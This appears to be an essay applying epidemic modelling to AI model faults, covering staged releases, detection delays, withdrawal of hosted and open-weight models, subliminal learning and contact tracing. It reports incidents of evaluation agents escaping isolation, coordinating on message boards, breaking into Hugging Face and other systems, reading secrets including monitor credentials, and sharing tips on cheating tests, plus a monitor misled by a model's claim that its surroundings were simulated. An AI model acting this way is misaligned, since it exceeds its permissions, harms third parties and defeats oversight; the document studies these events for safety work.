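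Few developers will want to wait 20 days, but a shorter trial may find nothing. A week at 1% produces 35 cases, and the chance that nobody reports any of them is 0.99^35, or 70%. Without a report, the developer would probably release the faulty version to everyone. A trial needs about 300 cases for a 95% chance of at least one report, which takes 60 days at 1% or six days at 10%. By this measure, OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o, which took about a day, was barely staged.

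One report is rarely enough to identify a fault, because users also complain about other things. Suppose the developer receives 100 unrelated complaints a day, give or take about ten, and a fault that occurs 500 times a day adds five more. Over n days the fault adds 5n complaints, while the random variation in the others grows only to about 10√n. The extra complaints exceed twice that variation after 16 days, by which time there have been 8,000 cases. If only 1% of users have the model, and only their complaints are counted, the same calculation gives 1,600 days and again 8,000 cases. This may be why Anthropic took weeks to recognise Claude's routing error despite users' complaints.

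Staging does reduce the number of cases before discovery if the developer finds faults by reading conversations instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 500 cases occur among 50 million uses each day. Reviewers who read 10,000 random conversations a day and always recognise the fault will find it once every ten days. At full release, 5,000 cases will have occurred by then. If the reviewers read only conversations with the new version during a 1% release, they still need ten days, but only 50 cases will have occurred, because the same amount of reading covers a much larger share of the new version's use.

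Software can check every conversation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. That is a lot for a whole service, but monitoring a 1% release would use only 0.2% as much computing power as running the models for the whole service. If monitoring raised the share of cases noticed from one in 100 to one in ten, about ten cases would occur before the first alarm. With a 1% release and a one-day reaction, the total would be 15 cases instead of 600. Monitoring mainly reduces the first term of the formula and staged release mainly reduces the second, so it makes sense to use both.

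#### Staging can hide a contagious fault

A small release can be falsely reassuring when a fault spreads between agents. Suppose only agents running the new version are susceptible to a harmful instruction, and R would be 1.66 if all agents ran it. If a share s of agents run it and agents meet at random, R is 1.66 × s, which stays below 1 until about 60% of agents run the new version. A developer could expand the release from 1% to 10% to 50% of agents, see every outbreak die out, and then have one spread out of control at full release.

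The developer would get a warning from the size of the outbreaks, but only if it records which cases are connected. Each infection from outside leads to an average of 1/(1 − 1.66s) cases, counting the first, which is 1.2 at a 10% release and about six at 50%. The developer could also give the new version to every agent in a few companies, instead of to a few agents in every company. R within those companies would then be close to its full value, and the developer would find out on a small scale whether the fault is contagious.

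The first report also has to come before the outbreak reaches the case-count threshold. In the earlier example, where cases double each generation, the tracers could still stop the outbreak at 128 cases but not at 256. If people report one case in 100, the first report comes on average at around the hundredth case, in the generation with 64 new cases, so the tracers have to start within one generation. If people report one case in ten, the first report comes three generations sooner, and the tracers have four generations to start. Doubling the number of tracers would gain only one generation. But if a generation lasts ten minutes, even four generations leave only 40 minutes.

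### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a developer can see a fault several times before recognising it. It happened while OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the agents got past the isolation they were supposed to work in. The main account is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

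| Date in 2026 | Signal | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 20 | First known file that agents left on a service shared by many test runs | None known |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message there, asking other agents for a missing file | None known |
| Around May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission; an internal team observes forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board | The runs are not known to have stopped |
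| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an evaluation and notice the message board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–6 | The shared service fails under the agents' activity; responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and blocks the weaknesses it knows of |
| July 7 | None known | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
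| July 8 | Agents get past their isolation again and set up a new message board | None known |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | None; OpenAI is unaware of it |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | Another security alert | OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation runs |
| July 20 | The two companies' findings match | OpenAI recognises its agents' role, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |

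The detection delay depends on what counts as the first case. The alert on July 19 came 68 days after the first message, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, and eight days after the July intrusion began. The broader definitions are more useful for containment because they include events that staff could have acted on before the worst harm. If an agent reaching the internet without permission counts as a case, OpenAI's staff had observed a case more than six weeks before the intrusion.

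Even earlier, on May 26, agents had used other people's accounts to create projects on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

The information was therefore split among several people, and those who needed it did not have all of it. The June responders had identified the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not grasp its existence and significance in early July. The test itself may have contributed, since a warning about hacking is easy to dismiss when the agents' task is to hack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the May observation and the June alert as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the accompanying post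 that they "should have".

The July clean-up fixed the damaged service but not the agents' tendency to look for ways around their restrictions, much like disinfecting a hospital ward and then readmitting the same infectious patients. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' message board, but they had a new one a day after the evaluations resumed.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the period from July 7 to July 13. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One agent worked out a way to get data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using that method. If each participating agent is a case, cases grew from one to hundreds in less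 than a working day. Even a one-day delay in detection would have been too long to keep the outbreak small.

The agents first reached the internet after the rebuild just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, and first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 4:38 a.m. on July 11. OpenAI therefore had about three days in which stopping the evaluation would have prevented the intrusion.

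The response on July 19 was fast compared with the cases in the previous section. The alert came at 12:03 p.m. UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 5:37 p.m. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Withdrawing the model took much longer, even though it had no customers and ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. By July 23 OpenAI had received reports that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on July 29 it found another version still running.

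The intrusion is better evidence about OpenAI's internal testing than about its public products, so it doesn't show how quickly the company notices faults in those products. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise systems during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. In internal testing, agents can do harm before a model has any users, when a staged release cannot help.

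### Earlier alarms and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working, but they did not cover these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day would have been ample time if someone had stopped the runs. But an incident is easier to detect once it has been studied. While reviewing past runs, OpenAI tuned its monitors to the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and a different fault might not resemble them. Staff had also received an alarm on June 27, almost two weeks earlier than an alarm a day before the breach would have come, and it did not lead them to stop the evaluation.

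The new procedure addresses that second problem more directly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. If the alert is in the most severe category, responders then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would stop an evaluation if nobody responds.

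Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. The June alert was correct, since responders confirmed that agents were using the message board. If it had counted as severe, responders would have been expected to pause the evaluation two weeks before the intrusion. On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33 p.m., about two hours before agents read the stored secrets. Both calculations assume that staff would have classed the alert as severe and paused the right runs. The rule would help less if a fault spread very fast. If agents passed on a fault and the number of cases doubled every ten minutes, there would be 64 times as many after an hour.

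Monitoring could also focus on the situations where trouble is most likely, much as health workers test more often in hospitals than in the general population. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. Watching long attempts at unsolved tasks would have covered most of the trouble with a fraction of the monitoring, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

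### Incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own evaluations, where it found three incidents that had raised no alarm, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and found the incidents the next day. In each, a Claude model that was supposed to be working in a simulation had gained access to a real organisation's systems because a misconfiguration had given it internet access.

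The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, but finding it took one day once people looked. The harm had long been done by then, since the runs had lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. In epidemic terms, θ was 100%, because all the harm came before anybody recognised the case.

Waiting for complaints would not have helped, because the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Hugging Face, by contrast, discovered its intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model published a malicious package on a public software registry. The registry's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

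Spot checks would probably have missed the incidents too. They involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of finding any of them.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, which is fairly good evidence that the 481 million transcripts contained no more like them.

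Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that can block an action in progress detected such behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards caught the other main incidents but would have missed the one with the malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and found no real harm. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of its actions can therefore fail when that account is wrong. This is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's estimate, because OpenAI's monitoring uses the model's reasoning, although it examines actions too.

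### What public incident data can show

Outsiders, such as regulators and researchers, mostly learn of faults from public reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such reports would serve as a warning system. It analysed 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news coverage.

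The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days, though a few very late reports account for much of this. The curve the researchers fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days. Neither figure measures how long developers took to notice, since a company may know within minutes that one of its cars has crashed. But a regulator who relied on the press would often learn of a fault weeks or months after it first did harm.

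The database was also a poor guide to whether things were getting better or worse. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the database with an official record. They used each source to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a score of 0.062 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Even with the best adjustment for late reports, a shift of two months, the correlation between the two series was only 0.2 and not statistically significant.

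One reason is that the database reflects what journalists find interesting. In October 2023 the driverless taxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the official record fell almost to zero, but in the database risk appeared to rise because press coverage had surged. Anyone using the database to judge whether the withdrawal had worked would have wrongly concluded that it had made things worse.

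The database covers more than California and includes events other than collisions, so the comparison is not entirely fair to it. It also contains few incidents, at most four a month. Abraham and colleagues found that people who knew the industry could learn more from the same reports by reading them in detail. These readers identified when companies had expanded or stopped their services, and two of the dates matched important changes in the official record. The researchers recommend that experts use the data to help judge the phase of a problem, and that governments set reporting deadlines, from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Such deadlines would shorten the time between a company recognising an incident and others hearing of it, but not the time the company takes to recognise it.

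Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people, reach the database much faster, with a median delay of one day for incidents since 2021. Yet Abraham and colleagues estimate that the risk, relative to the availability of the tools and to media attention, rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. The estimate is rough because they inferred the tools' availability from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. But slow reporting can hardly explain why the problem persisted. People had copied the tools thousands of times, and no company or regulator could recall them.

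## What remains after a model is withdrawn?

Withdrawing a faulty model stops new cases but does not fix existing ones. Epidemiologists call the number of new cases in a period *incidence* and the number of people who are ill at a given time *prevalence*. Closing a contaminated well soon brings incidence to zero, while prevalence falls only as patients recover or die. With software, prevalence may not fall until someone repairs the damage, such as a crashed computer or a wrong entry in a medical record.

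### An update withdrawn in 78 minutes

An accident with ordinary software shows how much work can remain after a withdrawal. The security company CrowdStrike makes a program that watches for attacks on its customers' computers and regularly receives new files over the internet. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company released a faulty file that crashed Windows computers, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It had a good version in place by 05:27, according to its alert *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), and computers that came online after that were safe.

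For CrowdStrike's faulty file, the detection and reaction delays totalled 78 minutes, compared with about five days for OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o. Yet Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had already crashed 8.5 million computers. A computer that crashes whenever it starts usually can't download a corrected file, so staff had to repair each one by hand unless they could automate the process, as TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains. Repairing them all by hand at 15 minutes each would take more than two million hours.

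Technicians at many companies shared this work, and by July 29 the number of Windows computers running CrowdStrike's program was back to about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CBS News reported estimated losses of more than $5 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. The crashed computers did not cause others to crash, so there was a backlog of repairs but no case-count threshold.

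An even faster withdrawal would still have left many computers to repair. If the crashes occurred at a steady rate, about 109,000 computers failed each minute, so withdrawing the file after ten minutes would have left more than a million broken. Sending the file to 1% of customers first would have limited the number to about 85,000, even with the same 78-minute delay.

### Why one copy can be enough

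CrowdStrike could stop the crashes at their source, but the developer of an open-weight model may not be able to do even that. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI could roll back, with the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Taking that model off the site would not remove existing copies.

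How many downloads does it take before a recall becomes hopeless? Suppose a share a of the people who download a model would post it again after a takedown. If n people have it, the chance that nobody does so is

(1 − a)^n.

If one person in 10,000 would repost the model, the chance that no downloader would do so is 37% after 10,000 downloads and below 1% after 50,000. At gpt-oss-120b's download rate, 10,000 downloads take about two and a half hours and 50,000 take half a day. Reaching that many people would take longer, because many downloads are automatic or repeated. A developer can't know in advance who would repost the model. Because one such person is enough to keep it available, the threshold for a recall is one case, where a case is a copy held by someone willing to share it.

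A copied model file can last as long as someone keeps it, whereas patients recover or die, sometimes before infecting anyone. If each copy leads to b new copies a year, and a share d of all copies disappears each year, then R, the average number of new copies each copy leads to before it disappears, is roughly b/d. If each copy is shared only once every five years (b = 0.2) and 2% of copies disappear each year (d = 0.02), R is 10. Because storage is cheap, d can be very small, so even slow sharing can keep R above 1.

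### The LLaMA leak and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta lost control of LLaMA, a family of language models, in 2023. On February 24 it offered the models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove.

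Meta had more success on GitHub, which records which projects are copies of others. In response to a notice from Meta dated March 20 (Meta, 2023), GitHub took down a network of 403 linked projects at once. But the takedown came more than two weeks after the leak. In June, two US senators complained that the model was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Josh Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

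Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, also remained available after its removal. Stanford researchers had called an older version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. In August 2024 the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Software that loaded the model from its old address stopped working. But when a user asked for help in the forum thread *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, another user pointed to a copy on the same site. A second copy, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, includes a file identical to Runway's original.

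Many people seem to have used these copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks models added to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. Two entries with the same names as the copies had 2.4% and 1.1%, which together exceed the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single model on the list. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of models that nobody was maintaining, so it may never have tried to stop the copies, and a determined campaign might have achieved more.

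### Downloads and modified versions

Open models are also spreading faster than before. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, whose total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated software may fetch the same model repeatedly, and a company may download a model once and run it on thousands of machines.

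Many people also modify the models they download. They may *fine-tune* a model (train it further on new examples) or *quantize* it (compress it to run on cheaper computers). Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that Hugging Face was gaining more than 100,000 models a month in 2025. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct descendants had descendants of their own, much as a few patients cause most infections in superspreading.

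The ten largest families grew slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. An epidemic that runs out of susceptible people follows the same S-shaped curve, but so does a product that goes out of fashion.

A compressed copy of a model usually has the same fault as the original, but fine-tuning may remove the fault, leave it or add another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to assess both the version they release and the range of versions others might make. Warnings about a fault may not reach the people who run these versions. Laufer and colleagues found that a modified model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and according to Horwitz and colleagues, fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face list their parent model.

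### Do the remaining copies matter?

A model that nobody can recall may still fall out of use. Lambert and Brand report that the Llama family's share of open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Their data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so some use may be missing. People also kept building on the family, which accounted for about a tenth of new modified models in early 2026. Old models often have high download counts, but Longpre and colleagues attribute most of those downloads to outdated software that fetches a model without really using it.

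Releasing a newer model is a good remedy for a fault that users dislike. If a model misreads doses, hospitals will want to replace it as soon as they know about the problem and have a better model. But if the fault is a missing safeguard, the people most likely to cause harm have a reason to keep the old version. They will not switch to a safe successor, though they might switch to a more capable one without safeguards.

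Sites that host models can also make harmful versions harder to find. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies, so closing those accounts would remove about half of the copies from the site. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared. But copies from other accounts and on other sites remain, and Hugging Face does not seem to have acted against most of these models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but in July still hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

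Open access also has benefits that a recall would destroy. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, helped Hugging Face contain the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques that others worked out on open ones. A hospital that runs its own copy can also refuse a faulty update, whereas a mistake by the developer of a hosted model can reach every customer in an hour, as CrowdStrike's did.

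There are good reasons to publish some models' weights, but publication cannot be reversed, so most of the opportunity to contain a faulty open-weight model early comes before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes every step before release more important. Casper and colleagues suggest widening access in stages, so that a developer can watch how people use a model while it can still be withdrawn. They also recommend testing what happens when someone retrains the model to cause harm. When they wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

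### What a hosted model leaves behind

A hosted model's outputs remain even after the developer shuts it down completely. Suppose the model that turns 2,5 mg into 25 mg causes 500 wrong prescriptions a day, each for 30 days of treatment, and the developer rolls it back after ten days. By then 5,000 patients have a wrong prescription and have been taking the medicine for five days on average. They have taken 25,000 daily doses at the wrong strength and will take another 125,000, five-sixths of the total, unless someone stops them.

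Rolling the model back one day earlier would have prevented 15,000 wrong doses, while reaching all 5,000 patients within five days of the rollback would prevent 100,000. When harm continues after the faulty output, finding the people affected can therefore prevent more of it than withdrawing the model a little sooner, but this requires something like contact tracing.

Other outputs differ in how far anyone can undo them. If an agent writes a security hole into 500 programs, the owners have to fix each program, and the hole may spread if people copy the code. Removing the malicious package that one of Anthropic's models had published did not undo its effects on the 15 systems that had already run it. X can delete sexualised images that Grok posted, but not the copies people have saved. A company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't do the same for a leaked diagnosis.

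Decisions and beliefs can be the hardest effects to reverse. A bank can reopen a loan application that a faulty model rejected, but the applicant may have lost the house in the meantime. Someone who left a job because GPT-4o praised the idea does not get the job back when OpenAI restores the previous version. Corrections can help, but some people who saw the error never see the correction, and others may not believe it.

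### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often use one model's outputs to train another, so a fault might also survive in a later model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that removing every faulty output from the training data may not be enough to prevent this.

Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded all answers that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then often named the owl as its favourite animal, although its training data did not mention animals. Harmful behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

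In these experiments, the effect occurred only if teacher and student started from the same *base model*, the model before any further training. That makes it less likely that a rival company's model would pick up a fault by training on text from the web. But a developer's withdrawn model and its successor may well share a base, and the developer may have used the withdrawn model to write training data for its successor. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledged that the traits they tested were simple and that the mechanism was unclear.

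Later papers disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested this with 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student model with the smallest possible adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change freely.

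Students with large adapters hardly learned the preference from 10,000 sequences, but they did learn it when the researchers penalised large changes to the adapter. More data also strengthened the effect, as long as the examples were new. Feng and colleagues suspect that a student that cannot change much has to find a simple rule behind the data, and that "be like a model that loves cats" is such a rule. They reported results for each type of student at the training speed that produced the strongest effect, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to what a developer should expect. But small adapters and large datasets are common in practice.

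Studies have mostly supported the condition that the teacher and student share a base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved at counting letters after training on a better teacher's answers to unrelated questions. In one set-up, it reached 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 percentage points above its base model. A student with a different base gained nothing, although it could learn the task when the researchers taught it directly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found measurable transfer between small models with different starting points, training data or designs, and Feng and colleagues also found some, but it was weak.

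*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "you love owls" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and training on the teacher's outputs shifts the student's activity in a similar direction. Part of this direction is specific to each model, which would explain why transfer is weaker between different models. The explanation also fits some cases where transfer failed. Students did not learn to favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs from number sequences, and the researchers could not produce these preferences by shifting a model's activity directly either.

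Most of this evidence concerns traits such as a favourite animal, so it is uncertain whether an ordinary error, such as overlooking decimal commas, would pass from teacher to student in the same way. The students also trained only on the teacher's outputs, whereas a real model learns from many sources. The finding is therefore a poor basis for predicting an epidemic like the one in Wang's model of contaminated training data. But it does give a company good reason to check which of its later models trained on a withdrawn model's outputs and, if any share its fault, to retrain them without those outputs.

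### What each measure can and cannot reverse

| Measure | Can stop or reverse | Cannot reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling back or shutting down a hosted model | New faulty outputs | Effects of earlier outputs; traits in models that trained on them |
| Recalling copies from known partners | Use of those copies, if every partner complies | Use of copies that partners have passed on |
| Removing open weights from a website | Easy access for casual users | Use of existing copies, reposts and modified versions elsewhere |
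| Releasing a better open model | Use of the old one by people who dislike its fault | Use by people who prefer the old one because of its fault |
| Repairing code or correcting records and prescriptions | Future harm from the errors that someone finds | Harm already done; errors that nobody can locate |
| Replacing leaked passwords | Further access with the old passwords | Theft that has already happened; leaks of personal facts |
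| Publishing a correction | Some of the false beliefs | Beliefs of people who miss or reject it; many decisions based on the error |
| Retraining a later model without the faulty model's outputs | Traits it learned from those outputs | The same traits in other developers' models |

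## Does contact tracing have a counterpart for harm done through AI models?

When a faulty model has given 5,000 patients the wrong dose, somebody has to find those patients after the rollback. Health workers who trace the contacts of an infected person do similar work. They confirm a case, list its contacts, reach them and get them to act. A contact lost at any of these steps stays lost, so the success rates multiply. Suppose the developer's records contain 90% of the wrong prescriptions, clinics can match 80% of those to a patient, they reach 85% of these patients, and 90% of the people they reach get a corrected prescription. Then

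0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.55,

and about 2,250 of the 5,000 patients go on taking the wrong dose, although no single step went badly.

| Step | In an outbreak | After a fault in a model | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm a case | Test the patient | Check whether an output contains the fault | Usage logs |
| List its contacts | Ask the patient about recent meetings | Find out who received the output, or which agents and later models took it in | Account identity, agent identifiers, lists of software components, records of model ancestry |
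| Reach them | Phone or visit | Write to the user, the company or the owner of the website | Up-to-date contact details |
| Get them to act | Quarantine | Correct a record, change a password, delete a file, retrain a model | Legal authority, or a good reason to cooperate |

### Forward tracing, from the model to those it affected

A developer that traces forward begins with its usage logs, which store requests and answers. These logs are more reliable than a patient's memory, but the developer needs a criterion to search them by. Flattery is much harder to define than a misread decimal comma, which a program can find by comparing the number in the doctor's note with the number in the answer.

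Even a good criterion produces many false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose there are 5,000 cases among 500 million conversations. A program that recognises 95% of the cases and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will flag 4,750 cases and about 500,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 106 is correct. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 4,500 cases and 500 false alarms, provided the two checks don't make the same mistakes.

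OpenAI is using such stages in the review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Zahn writes in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the review starts with a broad search, AI models narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators look at what is left. The records total about 50 petabytes, and the search runs on about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day. A month at that rate costs at least $15 million, or very roughly $150,000 for each organisation OpenAI had notified by late September.

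#### Who received the output?

In the dosing example, the logs identify only the software firm's account. The firm knows who the clinics are, but only the clinics know who the patients are, so both have to pass the warning on.

A list of software components, which some software makers supply with their programs, could shorten this chain. If the list named the AI model and its version, a clinic could see that it was affected without waiting to be told. But the list covers only the programs the clinic itself uses. In 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and Duo reports that many of the affected organisations did not use MOVEit themselves but had given their data to somebody who did.

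A system that records only who changed each file is of little use for tracing infections among agents. In the simulated office, one file directly infected 14 assistants, and an investigator would have needed a record of who opened it to find them all.

#### The notices OpenAI sent

On July 28, a week after first acknowledging its agents' role in the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It promised to notify the owners of the services directly. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations about activity by its agents. Judging by the published cases, most of this activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

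OpenAI sends a notice if a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or made its systems less available to others. When in doubt, OpenAI prefers to send one. A notice therefore doesn't mean anybody was hacked, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) points out.

Contact tracers also warn far more people than turn out to be infected. The review by Juneau and colleagues includes a study of the first ten travel-related COVID-19 cases in the United States, in which two of 445 close contacts developed the disease. Taiwan sent text messages to 627,386 people who might have crossed paths with passengers from a cruise ship, and found no cases among them. Text messages cost very little, so sending them may still have been sensible.

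Notifying the affected agencies was the slow part. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed the websites of four Australian public bodies in unauthorised ways. OpenAI's review found this in mid-August. The agencies were told between September 10 and 24, with the first notice coming almost four weeks after the discovery. That notice was emailed to a general government inbox, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was unacceptable.

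The delay probably did little further damage in Australia, because the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to a portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI found that its agents had not accessed any individual's records. The same delay would have made notices about wrong prescriptions almost useless. If a warning reached the 5,000 patients 26 days after the rollback, most of their prescriptions would already have run out, and the warning could prevent only about 4,000 of the remaining 125,000 wrong doses.

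A developer also has little power over the people it warns. Hong Kong made quarantine mandatory for close contacts of COVID-19 patients and checked on some of them with electronic wristbands. OpenAI could only ask hosting companies to remove the 53 images from ChatGPT users that its agents had posted on the internet. It got most of them taken down, but in late September it was still lobbying the companies to remove the rest.

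### Backward tracing, from the harm to its source

Backward tracing can find more cases than forward tracing when a few cases cause most of the infections. A person who has infected many others is more likely than average to be the source of any particular case. With the negative binomial distribution used for superspreading, the source of a randomly chosen case has infected on average

1 + R(1 + 1/k)

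people. For R = 1.5 and k = 0.23, this is nine. Tracers who go back from a known case to its source can therefore expect to find eight other people whom the source infected, whereas going forward from the known case would lead them to 1.5 on average. In the simulated office, where R was 1.66 and k was 0.79, the numbers are 3.8 others going backward and 1.7 going forward. In a common-source outbreak, a single step back from any case leads to the source of all of them.

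#### Messages on a German wiki

In 2026 outside researchers traced a fault in AI agents back to its source, starting from DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. AI agents then used it for about two months as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the tests they were taking. Moderators began deleting the pages in June. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and a group called the Nightingale Collective published the findings on September 4.

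Counts of the agents' activity vary. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits, and SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, has an AI-written summary that gives more than 18,000 messages, though this figure may include activity on other sites.

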